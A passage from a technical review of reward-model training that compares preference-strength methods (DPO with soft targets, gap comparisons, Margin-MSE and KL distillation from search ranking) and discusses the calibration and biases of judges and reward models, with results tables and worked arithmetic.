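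The 7B chatbot was also better calibrated on a collection of human preferences, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.7 points compared with 19.8 for the DPO model. But it was also more accurate, at 67.7% compared with 58.3%. If the DPO model was mostly overconfident, a 9.4-point rise in its accuracy would lower its ECE by about that much, even if its confidence stayed the same. So the chatbot's lower ECE isn't clear evidence that the student learned better-sized gaps.

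The evidence that finite targets limit overfitting is better. In a run of three passes through the data, the DPO model's gaps on held-out pairs rose sharply in the third pass and its MT-bench score dropped. With target probabilities, the gaps stayed moderate and the score kept improving, although it was lower than the DPO model's after the first pass.

Kim, Seo and colleagues also trained separate reward models this way. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 63.6% to 65.7% for the 2B model and from 73.3% to 74.6% for the 7B model, though the 7B model's accuracy on reasoning fell from 70.2% to 64.1%. They then used each reward model to pick the best of several answers. The new models' picks scored 0.12 and 0.04 points higher on MT-bench than the baselines' when there were 256 answers to choose from, but slightly lower when there were 16. A reward model's errors matter more as the number of answers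 grows, because there are more chances that it overrates one, so the pattern is encouraging even though the differences are tiny.

When no teacher is available, they suggest estimating the gap from how similar the two answers are, with more similar answers getting a smaller gap. GPT-4's score gaps did tend to grow as similarity fell, but with a lot of variation. *APLOT* instead gives similar answers larger margins, which shows that there is little agreement about what a margin is for.

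### Comparing gaps instead of copying them

Preferences over preferences, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, keeps only which of two gaps is larger, so it discards part of the teacher's error. Suppose three pairs have true gaps of 1, 2 and 3, and the teacher gives 1, 4 and 9. A model trained by regression on the teacher's gaps would learn the distorted values, but all three comparisons between the gaps are still correct. A distortion that preserves the order of the gaps doesn't change the labels, even if no single scale factor could correct it.

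However, the distortion has to be the same for every prompt. If the teacher doubles the gaps between recipes but not between medical answers, a recipe pair with a true gap of 2 looks stronger than a medical pair with a true gap of 3. Length bias can also put preferences in the wrong order. The earlier teacher gives a gap of 2.5 to a pair with a true gap of 1 and a longer winner, but 1.9 to a pair with a true gap of 1.2 and a shorter winner.

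Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, first with labels computed from the existing scores. From about 60,000 preferences, they made 120,000 comparisons between preferences in two ways. In both, the model trains only on the stronger preference in each comparison. The random version pairs preferences at random, so the model trains on a preference stronger than 90% of the others nine times as often as on one stronger than 10%, which acts like a weight based on rank. The iterative version compares every preference with two weaker ones, so the model trains on all of them equally often.

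They compared both versions with plain DPO and with two uses of the raw score gaps, as margins and as weights. In the table, accuracy is for held-out UltraFeedback pairs, correlation is between the student's gaps and the teacher's, and the win rate is against plain DPO:

| Training | Accuracy | Correlation | Win rate | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | – | 75.5 |
| Raw gaps as margins | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% | 77.5 |
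| Raw gaps as weights | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% | 77.1 |
| Random comparisons | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% | 78.9 |
| Iterative comparisons | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% | 76.7 |

The random version reproduced the teacher's gaps slightly better than training on the gaps themselves. This is plausible because neither a margin nor a weight gives the student a gap to match. The experiments did not include regression or target probabilities, which do give the student a gap to match.

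Random comparisons and raw margins were nearly tied on answer quality. Their win rates differed by 1.1 points, which is no larger than the uncertainty in either figure. The judge was a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, so it may share the teacher's errors. A separate reward model gave a similar result, 64.3% compared with 62.8%.

Chittepu and colleagues conclude that the iterative version's gain, which brought it to 80% accuracy, may come mainly from how it selects pairs. The strength labels probably don't explain it, because accuracy rose slightly when the researchers flipped half of the labels at random, which removed all information about which preference was stronger.

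In a more realistic test, they took only 5,000 preferences and had the language model GPT-4.1 judge which of two was stronger. Its judgements matched the order of the UltraFeedback gaps 75.4% of the time, excluding ties. They tested only the random version here, because random pairs are easier to label:

| Training | Accuracy | Correlation | Win rate | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 62.8% | 0.12 | – | 73.1 |
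| Margin of 1 for every pair | 61.5% | 0.10 | 53.1% | 73.5 |
| Raw gaps as margins | 61.3% | 0.10 | 56.9% | 73.8 |
| Raw gaps as weights | 64.0% | 0.15 | 50.7% | 73.5 |
| Random comparisons | 63.0% | 0.14 | 62.2% | 73.6 |

Using the teacher's raw score gaps as margins lowered ranking accuracy by 1.5 points. A fixed margin of 1, which uses no information from the teacher, lowered it almost as much, while using the raw gaps as weights raised it. The drop therefore probably came from adding a margin rather than from errors in the gaps. Raw margins still improved the chatbot's answers, so ranking accuracy was a poor predictor of answer quality here.

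Random comparisons had a win rate 5.3 points higher than raw margins, a difference larger than the uncertainty. But the method also trained for almost twice as many steps, because each preference appears in several comparisons. With the full dataset, the researchers checked the effect of extra training by giving the other methods two passes. The win rate fell to 56.1% for raw margins and rose to 59.5% for weights. They report no such check for the 5,000 preferences.

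Another of their experiments suggests that the extra steps matter. With 7,500 preferences and labels computed from scores, raw gaps had a win rate of 60%. Random comparisons had 57% when there were as many comparisons as preferences, so that both methods trained for the same number of steps. Their win rate rose to 71% with twice as many comparisons and 77% with four times as many. Chittepu and colleagues emphasise this last result, a 17-point lead over raw gaps, but the fairest test is the one with equal training. There, raw gaps had a slightly higher win rate, although random comparisons ranked held-out pairs more accurately (67% compared with 65%).

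The tests with wrong labels are also hard to interpret. Flipping labels at random lowered the win rate of the random version, which suggests that the labels contained useful information. In a second test, the researchers made errors more likely when two preferences were close in strength, and the win rate stayed between 56% and 59% as errors increased. They take this as robustness to realistic mistakes. But at their highest noise setting, even the largest possible difference between two gaps on a ten-point scale, 9, would get the correct label only 64% of the time, and a difference of 2 would get it 53% of the time. The win rate was highest at this setting, where most labels were close to coin flips if the test used the UltraFeedback scores.

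None of these experiments isolates the method's theoretical advantage, which is that distortions that preserve the order of the gaps don't affect it. A researcher could test this by squaring a teacher's gaps and training again with each method. Squaring would change the margins, weights and regression targets but not the comparisons between preferences.

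## What has search ranking found about graded labels and teacher scores?

Search engineers faced many of these choices before chatbot developers did. A ranking model scores each document on how well it answers a query, and the search engine lists the documents in order of score. The training labels are often grades from people. In Web30K, a public dataset, raters graded about 119 documents per query from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (perfectly relevant). A reward model does the same job with a prompt in place of the query and answers in place of the documents. Each grade applies to a single document, so the strength of a preference between two documents is the difference between their grades.

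### From grades to a training loss

In 2000, Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer trained a ranking model on pairs of documents with different grades. Their loss penalised the model unless it scored the higher-graded document above the other by at least a fixed margin, whether the grades were one step apart or four.

RankNet, which Burges and colleagues published in 2005, replaced the fixed margin with the pairwise loss that reward models now use. The loss also accepts a soft label for each pair, which is a target probability that one document beats the other. These targets constrain each other because score gaps add up. If A should beat B 75% of the time and B should beat C 75% of the time, A has to beat C 90% of the time. Later papers usually drop the target probabilities and use "RankNet" for the version trained only on which document has the higher grade.

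McRank, from 2007, treats the grades as classes. It estimates the probability of each grade and ranks documents by their expected grade.

LambdaMART keeps the pairwise loss but weights each pair by how much a ranking metric would change if the two documents swapped places. The usual metric is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). A document with grade y has a gain of 2^y − 1, which is divided by log₂(position + 1), so documents further down the list count for less. The sum is then divided by the sum for the best possible order. Suppose a model ranks four documents like this:

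| Position | Grade | Gain | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.000 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 0.631 | 9.46 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.431 | 0.43 |

The total is 12.89 and the best order would give 17.39, so the NDCG is 0.74. Swapping the top two documents would add (15 − 3) × (1 − 0.631), or 4.43. Dividing that by 17.39 gives the pair's weight, 0.255. Swapping the bottom two would add only 0.069, for a weight of 0.004.

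The first pair therefore counts 64 times as much as the second, with a factor of 12 from the grades and 5.3 from the positions. The grade factor is a convention, much like the weights that NVIDIA and INF chose for reward models. It makes the step from grade 3 to grade 4 worth eight times the step from 0 to 1, and nobody estimated that ratio from the raters' behaviour. The position factor, which those reward models don't have, changes during training as the ranking model reorders the documents.

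### Does it matter how a model uses the grades?

*Learning to Rank when Grades Matter* (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2023) compared these approaches on three public datasets with the same neural network. The table shows NDCG for the top ten documents and, for two of the datasets, how often the model predicted the exact grade. "Weighted pairs" uses a weighting closely related to LambdaMART's.

| Training | Web30K | Yahoo | Istella | Exact grade, Web30K | Exact grade, Yahoo |
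|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on the grade | 0.500 | 0.772 | 0.712 | 55% | 51% |
| Classification by grade | 0.503 | 0.772 | 0.711 | 60% | 53% |
| Ordinal regression | 0.495 | 0.769 | 0.715 | 60% | 52% |
| Weighted pairs | 0.506 | 0.772 | 0.731 | 57% | 30% |
| Classification plus weighted pairs | 0.511 | 0.773 | 0.729 | 60% | 52% |

Istella was the only dataset on which weighted pairs ranked documents clearly better than the other single methods. Ordinal regression (here an ordered logit with one set of thresholds for all queries) ranked documents slightly worse than squared error on two of the three datasets, so learning the distances between grades did not reliably improve the ranking.

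Yan and colleagues criticise squared error for assuming that grades are equally spaced, and models trained with it predict the exact grade less often. But rounding could explain much of this lower accuracy. If a document has a 60% chance of a 0 and a 40% chance of a 2, its expected grade is 0.8, which rounds to 1, a grade it has no chance of getting. On Web30K, the average squared error was almost the same for squared-error training (0.541) as for classification (0.538), so assuming equal spacing did little harm there.

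The 30% for weighted pairs on Yahoo is worse than always guessing the most common grade. The researchers got grades from this model by freezing its scores and then fitting thresholds to them. A pairwise loss leaves an arbitrary constant in each query's scores, so one set of thresholds may not suit every query. Adding a classification loss, which fixes the constant, raised the figure to 52% without harming the ranking.

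A listwise loss uses all of a query's documents at once. The most common one converts the model's scores into probabilities that add up to 1, each proportional to e^score, and is lower when relevant documents get higher probability. With two documents, one of them relevant, this is the pairwise loss, so the two losses are the same for most reward models, which are trained on two answers per prompt.

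### Regressing on a teacher's gap

Grades from people are expensive, so large search datasets have few of them. MS MARCO contains 8.8 million passages and real queries from Bing, but usually only one passage per query has a relevance label. Researchers make up for the missing labels by scoring passages with a teacher model and training student models on its scores. The best teachers process the query and passage together, which is too slow for a live search engine. Most students process passages in advance, and the fastest design takes 14 milliseconds per query, compared with 950 for the teachers' design.

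In *Improving Efficient Neural Ranking Models with Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation*, Hofstätter, Althammer and colleagues (2020) noticed that different kinds of ranking model produce scores in different ranges, some mostly negative and others large and positive. They therefore trained student models to match the difference between the teacher's scores for a relevant and a non-relevant passage, instead of the scores themselves. They called this Margin-MSE, for mean squared error. Fisch and colleagues later used the same regression loss to train chatbots.

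The researchers compared Margin-MSE with two alternatives, using one teacher and three kinds of student. The figures are NDCG for the top ten passages over 49,000 queries:

| Training | ColBERT | BERT-DOT | TK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.417 | 0.373 | 0.384 |
| Pairwise loss, weighted by teacher's gap | 0.417 | 0.384 | 0.387 |
| Squared error on each score | 0.428 | 0.387 | 0.394 |
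| Margin-MSE | 0.431 | 0.388 | 0.398 |

Regression on the gap beat weighting by the gap for every student, which suggests that a gap is more useful as a target than as a weight. Reward model researchers have seldom made this comparison. Regression on the gap beat copying each score by only 0.001 to 0.004. The students could evidently adopt the teacher's range of scores without much trouble, although the method was designed so that they wouldn't have to.

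### Three teachers with different gaps

Hofstätter and colleagues also trained three teachers with the same labels and design but different starting language models. The distribution of score gaps differed for each teacher. A teacher's gaps therefore depend partly on its starting model, which is unrelated to how relevant the passages are.

The researchers saw the variety as a good reason to average the teachers' scores. The average ranked passages better (0.460) than the best single teacher (0.446). All six students also did better when trained on the average than on the first teacher alone, by 0.001 to 0.012. One student scored 0.451, higher than any single teacher. However, the first teacher was the weakest of the three, and the researchers did not train students on either of the others alone, so some of the students' gain may come from the better teachers rather than from averaging.

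Averaging raw scores also gives more influence to teachers with wider gaps. If three teachers give gaps of 2, 3 and 10, the average is 5, and two thirds of it comes from the last teacher, which is not necessarily more reliable than the others.

In *JaColBERTv2.5*, Clavié (2024) rescaled each teacher's scores before averaging to avoid this problem. None of the 11 teacher combinations tried for a Japanese search model beat the best single teacher on the overall average. The best combination scored 0.736, and the single teacher scored 0.738. That teacher was much stronger than most of the others, so averaging mainly diluted its scores.

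### When the teacher reverses the label

Margin-MSE ignores the human label, so if the teacher scores the "non-relevant" passage higher, the student learns the reversed order. Hofstätter and colleagues report that this affected only a few per cent of the training pairs, and that the reversed gaps were small. They read a few dozen of these pairs and found that the teacher was usually right. That is plausible for MS MARCO, where no one had checked most of the "non-relevant" passages.

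Reversals are a bigger issue for reward models. In *Secrets of RLHF*, about a quarter of the preference pairs had a negative average gap, even though a person had compared both answers in each pair. Some of those labels were wrong, but others may reflect a preference that the teacher's scores don't capture. A few dozen spot checks would not be enough to justify overruling a quarter of the annotators' choices.

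### Do score values add anything to order?

*RD-Suite* (Qin, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the values of a teacher's scores are important, not just their order. It tested eight ways of training a student ranker on a teacher's scores, in six settings. Regression on the gaps between scores had an average rank of 3.8 across the settings, while the pairwise loss, which uses only the teacher's order, had an average rank of 5.

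The ranks make the difference look larger than it is. The table shows NDCG for the top five documents, multiplied by 100:

| Setting | No teacher | Teacher's order | Regression on gaps | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 42.85 | 45.00 | 45.19 | 45.33 |
| Natural Questions (NQ) | 55.07 | 61.38 | 61.44 | 61.87 |
| NQ, teacher from MS MARCO | 55.07 | 58.76 | 58.91 | 59.30 |
| Same, without human labels | – | 46.84 | 47.05 | 47.28 |
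| Web30K | 41.07 | 40.98 | 40.90 | 41.11 |
| Istella | 57.18 | 57.37 | 57.51 | 57.69 |

Regression on the teacher's score gaps beat training on the teacher's order alone in five of six settings, but by only 0.11 points on average. Training on the order alone gave 92% of regression's improvement on MS MARCO and 99% on NQ. The listwise loss, which also uses score values, did slightly better than both.

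Order alone may not be enough for a reward model. In the text datasets, each query came with 50 documents, so the teacher's ranking gives the order of up to 1,225 pairs. A student can learn that two documents are far apart if the teacher ranks thirty others between them. With two answers per prompt, there is only one pair, and its order doesn't show how far apart the answers are.

In the third row of the table, a teacher trained on MS MARCO scored only 48.94 on NQ, well below the 55.07 of a student trained on NQ's own labels. Surprisingly, adding this teacher's scores to the labels still improved the student by about 4 points. Evidently a teacher can be worse than its student overall and still correctly score documents that the labels don't cover.

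Teachers helped little on Web30K and Istella. Qin, Jagerman and colleagues suspect this is because people had graded every document in both datasets, leaving less for a teacher to add. The students there were also simple linear models, which may not have been able to copy a more complex teacher. If the first explanation is right, the gaps between a teacher's scores should be most useful to developers who have no human grades of preference strength.

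Regression also depended on the scale of the teacher's scores in these experiments. When the researchers converted each query's scores into probabilities before regressing on the gaps, performance on MS MARCO fell to the level of training without a teacher, even though the order was unchanged. For example, scores of 6, 3 and 0 become about 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002, so two equal gaps of 3 become gaps of about 0.90 and 0.045.

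### Matching probabilities, and which documents to score

The main alternative to Margin-MSE turns the teacher's and the student's scores into probabilities over a query's documents and minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which measures how much they differ. With two documents, this amounts to using σ(teacher's gap) as a soft label. In small-scale runs with 32 documents per query, Clavié got an average score of 0.705 with KL divergence and 0.695 with Margin-MSE. Three mixtures of the two scored between 0.693 and 0.700, so none beat KL divergence alone.

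Which loss does better seems to depend on the spread of the teacher's scores. Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Negatives*, gave a teacher 200 other passages to score for each query alongside the relevant one, rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, and chose eight of the 200 for training in various ways. The table shows how well two students then found the relevant passage, measured by the average of 1 divided by its position (counting only the top ten):

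| Passages chosen | BERT, KL | BERT, Margin-MSE | co-condenser, KL | co-condenser, Margin-MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0.142 | 0.053 | 0.255 | 0.006 |
| Lowest scores | 0.149 | 0.192 | 0.178 | 0.251 |
| Random | 0.243 | 0.246 | 0.295 | 0.287 |
| Evenly spread scores | 0.266 | 0.262 | 0.313 | 0.307 |

The losses performed almost equally well when scores were evenly spread, but Margin-MSE collapsed when only the highest-scoring passages were used. This is probably because these passages score about as high as the relevant one, so nearly every target gap is close to zero and a student can meet the targets by giving every passage the same score.

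Jang and colleagues describe KL divergence as the more stable loss, but it did worse with the lowest-scoring passages. The rescaling probably explains this too. If the relevant passage scores 1 and the other eight score 0, the target probability for the relevant one is e/(e + 8), or only about 25%, while Margin-MSE still has a target gap of 1.

Reward model developers also often select pairs by the gap between their scores. For example, each of Skywork's Magpie pairs contains the highest- and lowest-scoring of five answers. That works with the pairwise loss, but a student model trained to predict the gaps by regression would have few examples of small differences.

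### Why cap large gaps and skip near-ties?

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Yuanbao-Reranker*, describe a recent family of ranking models from the Chinese company Tencent. Each training group has one relevant document and three non-relevant ones, with scores from a teacher, Qwen3-Reranker-8B. The student learns to label each document as relevant or not, and a second loss covers the gaps between the documents:

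loss on a pair = max(0, m − student's gap)

Here m is the teacher's gap, capped at 4. The loss is zero once the student's gap reaches m, so the student isn't penalized for exceeding the teacher's gap.

The scores are on a logistic scale, where a score of 4 means a 98% probability of relevance. Above 4, a wider gap between scores barely changes the probabilities, so Xu and colleagues want the student model to use its limited capacity elsewhere.

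They chose a minimum instead of a target partly because capped gaps can be inconsistent. Suppose the teacher scores three documents 2, −1 and −4. The gaps are 3, 3 and 6, and the cap reduces the 6 to 4. No scores can match all three capped gaps exactly, since the two gaps of 3 add up to 6. Minimizing squared error would give gaps of 2.33, 2.33 and 4.67, making the two accurate gaps too small. If the capped gaps are minimums, the teacher's own scores satisfy all three.

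The researchers ignore pairs whose teacher gap is 0.2 or less. Their loss pulls equally hard on every pair that falls short of the teacher's gap, however large that gap is, so without this rule a teacher's preference of 0.1 could move the student as much as a preference of 4. They also drop the gap loss for any group where the teacher scores a non-relevant document above the relevant one. So when the teacher and the label disagree, they follow the label, whereas Hofstätter and colleagues followed the teacher.

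They tested four versions of the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, on five groups of search benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Relevance labels only | 69.20 |
| Plus squared error on capped gaps | 63.94 |
| Plus minimum gaps, relevant against non-relevant | 69.69 |
| Plus minimum gaps, all pairs | 70.43 |

Squared error lowered the score by more than 5 points, but this isn't evidence against Margin-MSE, which has no cap and so no contradictory targets. The relevance labels also push the gap between relevant and non-relevant documents well past 4, and squared error then pulls it back. Both gap losses had a weight of 0.1, but squared error pulls much harder on large errors, so a smaller weight might have prevented much of the drop.

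The experiment didn't test the cap or the near-tie rule separately, so it doesn't show whether either helps. Each version was also trained only once. Minimum gaps added 1.23 points, less than the 1.99 points gained by choosing non-relevant documents with the teacher's help instead of at random.

More than half of that benefit came from comparing non-relevant documents with each other. These documents all have the same relevance label, so the labels don't show which is closer to being relevant. The student put all three documents in the teacher's order in 36% of held-out groups with labels alone, and in 70% with minimum gaps. Reward models have a similar problem when the training data contain only a good answer and a bad one, since they then have to generalise to rank two bad answers.

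Xu and colleagues also found that the teacher's raw scores were typically higher for short encyclopaedic passages than for long technical or legal ones, an example of a teacher whose scale differs by topic. A single cutoff would have favoured short, easy documents, so they selected the best examples separately within each source and length range. This method works for choosing data, but it doesn't correct the scores.

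### Scores that are also probabilities

Some ranking scores have to be right in size as well as order. In an advertising auction, the value of showing an ad is roughly the bid times the probability of a click. A $1 bid with a 10% chance of a click is worth 10 cents, and a $3 bid with a 4% chance is worth 12 cents. If a model doubles the log-odds of each click, the predicted chances become 1.2% and 0.17%. Their order is unchanged, but the first ad now wins the auction, at 1.2 cents against 0.5.

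*Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models* (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by changing the ranking loss so that training also fixes the scale of the scores. It reports nearly optimal ranking and calibration on public benchmarks and on a large dataset of Google search ads. The change also stopped scores from drifting without limit, which can happen when a model trains continuously on new data with a loss that stays the same when a constant is added to every score.

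One version of this approach adds a pointwise loss, which fits each document's probability of a click, to a listwise ranking loss. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two losses favour different gaps between documents' scores. Suppose people click on one document 80% of the time and on another 40% of the time. The pointwise loss is lowest when the scores are log(0.8/0.2) and log(0.4/0.6), a gap of 1.79. The listwise loss is lowest when e^score is twice as large for the first document, a gap of log 2, or 0.69. The paper resolves this conflict by replacing e^score with σ(score) in the listwise loss. The scores that minimise the pointwise loss then give σ(score) values of 0.8 and 0.4, and this 2:1 ratio also minimises the listwise loss.

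They compared the methods on the same three public datasets, with grades reduced to relevant or not. Each cell shows NDCG for the top ten documents, followed by ECE:

| Training | Web30K | Yahoo | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 0.463 / 0.122 | 0.685 / 0.181 | 0.656 / 0.028 |
| Listwise | 0.458 / 0.550 | 0.699 / 0.247 | 0.684 / 0.956 |
| Listwise, rescaled afterwards | 0.458 / 0.133 | 0.699 / 0.196 | 0.684 / 0.025 |
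| Pointwise plus listwise | 0.467 / 0.151 | 0.701 / 0.185 | 0.686 / 0.027 |
| Compatible version | 0.468 / 0.128 | 0.705 / 0.155 | 0.690 / 0.024 |

Listwise training ranked documents better than pointwise training on two datasets, though the researchers chose the listwise models for their ranking and the pointwise models for the accuracy of their probabilities. The listwise scores were useless as probabilities. Combining the two losses improved the ranking on all three datasets, so calibrating the scores did not make the ranking worse. In a live test on YouTube search, the version with compatible losses raised the click rate by 0.66%, and YouTube adopted it.

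A reward model wouldn't need this repair, because the pairwise loss has no such conflict. If people click on the two documents independently, they click on only the first 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6) and on only the second 8% of the time (0.4 × 0.2). Those odds of 6 to 1 give a gap of log 6, or 1.79, the same as the pointwise loss gives. A developer could therefore add judgements of single answers, such as "acceptable" or "not acceptable", to a reward model's comparisons. In theory this would set the constant for each prompt without distorting the gaps, if people compare answers by the same standard they use to accept them.

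The other option is to correct the scores after training, as in the third row of the table. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) describes a separate layer that converts a ranking model's scores into click probabilities, taking the context of the search into account. Bai (2025), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems*, uses a flexible network that can change the spacing between scores but not their order, and the video company Kuaishou has deployed it. For models that read text, *Explain then Rank* (2024) argues that calibrated losses are harder to apply during training, in part because listwise losses need a lot of memory.

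All these systems can check their probabilities against clicks. No similar data exists for the size of a difference in quality, so these methods can calibrate a reward model's probabilities but not the scale of its scores.

### Where chatbots differ from search

Findings from search ranking apply best to reward models that only have to choose among finished answers. A system that generates sixteen answers and shows the user the best one is doing a small search, so the top of the list should matter most. Reinforcement learning, however, uses the reward of every answer the policy might give, and the difference between a bad answer and a catastrophic one can decide whether a bold policy is better than a cautious one. A model trained with LambdaMART's weights would hardly learn that difference, because LambdaMART weights each pair by its effect on NDCG. Swapping two documents in positions 99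 and 100 changes NDCG about a thousandth as much as swapping a pair with the same two grades in positions 1 and 2.

Search also compares documents only within a query, so researchers can discard the scale of each query's scores. Clavié and Jang et al. both rescaled every query's scores to run from 0 to 1. If a teacher's scores for several answers span 0.5 points on a recipe and 10 points on a medical question, both ranges become 1. This preserves the ranking but removes the information that the medical answers differ more, which is the main thing a reward model could learn from score gaps but not from order.

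The largest difference from reward modeling is that a ranking model scores documents that already exist. Xu and colleagues' models reorder 100 documents that another system has retrieved. If the model badly overrates one document in a thousand, the average NDCG barely changes. A policy in reinforcement learning generates new answers and moves towards whatever scores highest, so it can learn to answer every prompt with the kind of text the reward model overrates. Website owners also adapt their pages to search engines, but the benchmarks don't measure this because they use fixed collections.

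This affects which methods are safe to borrow. In search, exceeding a minimum gap does no harm because the order stays the same. In reinforcement learning, a student gap of 12 where the teacher gave 4 exaggerates the reward. With β at 1, it multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 163,000 instead of 55. A developer who wanted to cap a teacher's gaps for reinforcement learning would need an upper limit on the student's gap as well as a lower one.

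## How accurate are model judges' score gaps, and can they be corrected?

A student model copies the biases and errors of scale of its teacher, which is usually a language model that grades answers (a judge) or an existing reward model. It is therefore worth checking how accurate the teacher's score gaps are before training on them. With about a hundred human labels, a developer can make either kind of teacher's confidence match, on average, how often it is right. Errors that vary by prompt, length or source are harder to remove.

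### From an answer to a score

The simplest kind of judge is a language model that writes a grade, for example from 1 to 10. Before writing, it assigns a probability to each grade. Suppose it gives an answer a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. If the developer always takes the most likely grade, this answer gets an 8, as does every other answer whose most likely grade is 8, so the gaps between them are all zero. If the model instead picks grades at random according to its probabilities, two answers with this same 60–40 split will get different grades 48% of the time, and the gap between them will be noise.

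Averaging several random grades reduces the noise. With ten grades per answer, the gap between those two answers has a standard error of about 0.2. Reading the probabilities directly takes less compute, since one run gives the exact average of 7.6. It also separates answers that share a most likely grade. But if an overconfident judge puts 99% on the 8, the average is almost 8, and answers graded this way are nearly tied again.

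Another method is to ask the judge whether the answer is good and use the probability of "yes" as the score. These probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, which compresses the gaps between scores at either end. Scores of 0.98 and 0.999 are about as far apart as scores of 0.50 and 0.52, but the odds of "yes" are 49 to 1 at 0.98 and 999 to 1 at 0.999. Converting the scores to log-odds makes the first gap 3.0 and the second 0.08.

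### Unstable grades and frequent ties

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured these problems in 12 judges. Each judge graded the chosen and rejected answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times per answer. The most consistent judges gave their own most frequent grade only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so about half the time.

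The grades also bunched near the top of the scale. On a ten-point scale, some judges gave rejected answers an average between 7 and 8, which leaves little room for the chosen answers to score higher. The table shows how often two of the judges scored the chosen answer higher, tied the answers, or scored the rejected one higher:

| Judge and scale | Chosen higher | Tie | Rejected higher |
|---|---|---|---|
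| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale helped Llama, which got most of its newly broken ties right. InternLM broke even more ties but got almost exactly half of them wrong, so its extra grades added only noise. GPT-4 had picked the chosen answers, so some of these "errors" may be GPT-4's mistakes rather than the judge's.

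Girrbach and colleagues then compared written grades with scores read from the model's probabilities. The probability-based scores ranked pairs at least as accurately, with an average gain of up to 5 percentage points. For judges with poor output probabilities, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations gave a better score. Correlation with ratings from people or GPT-4 is a more relevant test of the size of scores. For strong judges, it was close to 0.6 both for written grades and for averages over the probabilities, which means the scores account for about 36% of the variation in the ratings. The "yes" probabilities had a much lower correlation, presumably because they are squeezed near 0 and 1.

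Judges that compare two answers side by side have fewer ties, but their preferences can depend on which answer comes first. Nandakishore (2026) found in *CLM-as-a-Judge* that Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter judge, changed its decision on 21.9% of items when the answers were swapped. A reward model of similar size, which scores each answer separately, did so on 0.2%. Qwen3-8B was also biased toward longer answers. When the shorter answer was right, it picked the longer one 34% of the time. Its overall figures imply that when the longer answer was right, it picked the shorter one only about half as often.

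### How well calibrated are existing reward models?

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (*Calibrated Preference Learning*, 2026) measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. The Bradley-Terry model extends naturally to four answers by making the probability that an answer is best proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. (The printed formula uses r instead of e^r, presumably a misprint, since r could give negative probabilities.) The researchers computed the expected calibration error (ECE) over all four probabilities.

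More accurate reward models were generally better calibrated. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in the first two areas, whereas a small slip can make a mathematical answer completely wrong.

Overconfidence could be a less interesting explanation for the overall correlation. Suppose every reward model always gives one answer a probability near 100%. A model that is right 90% of the time would have an ECE of 5 points, and one that is right 70% of the time would have an ECE of 15. Accuracy and calibration would be perfectly correlated even though no model's confidence varied with its chance of being right.

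Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, put a recent Skywork reward model's raw rewards through the logistic function to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The estimates averaged 90%, but only 47% of the answers were correct. Training on comparisons leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards, so the logistic function of a single reward has no particular meaning, and the gaps between rewards could still be accurate.

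General-purpose language models are often badly calibrated as judges too. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an expected calibration error of 26.7 points for Qwen-2.5-32B when the model sorts RewardBench answers into bad, normal and good.

### A bias that depends on the source

Liu and colleagues at Skywork found another kind of error when they used the reward model ArmoRM to score candidate training pairs from the Magpie datasets, in which different Llama models had written the answers. ArmoRM often rated answers from an 8-billion-parameter model above those from two 70-billion-parameter models. The researchers attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and corrected it by hand, subtracting 0.1 from the scores of the 8B model's data and 0.05 from those of the older 70B model's data. After this correction and further filtering, only 42 of the roughly 98,000 pairs from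 the 8B model remained.

The correction used no human labels, and the researchers did not look for the best offsets. It relies on the assumption that larger models write better answers. That assumption is reasonable, but each Llama model had also written its own prompts. The 8B model may have written easier ones, in which case ArmoRM's higher scores could have been correct.

In Skywork's data, both answers in a pair come from the same model, so the offset cancels in the score gap and affects only which pairs are kept. If a pair mixes answers from different models, the offset biases the gap and, like length bias, can reverse a close preference. A student could then learn to prefer the smaller model's style.

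### Rescaling with one or two numbers

The simplest correction for an overconfident teacher is temperature scaling, which divides every gap by a constant T. The developer needs some pairs with human labels to choose T. For example, a gap of 2 predicts that people will agree with the teacher 88% of the time. If they agree on only 73% of the pairs with that gap, the gap should have been 1, so T is 2. In practice, the developer picks the T that gives the best predictions over all the labelled pairs.

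Platt scaling fits two numbers instead of one:

probability = σ(a × score + b)

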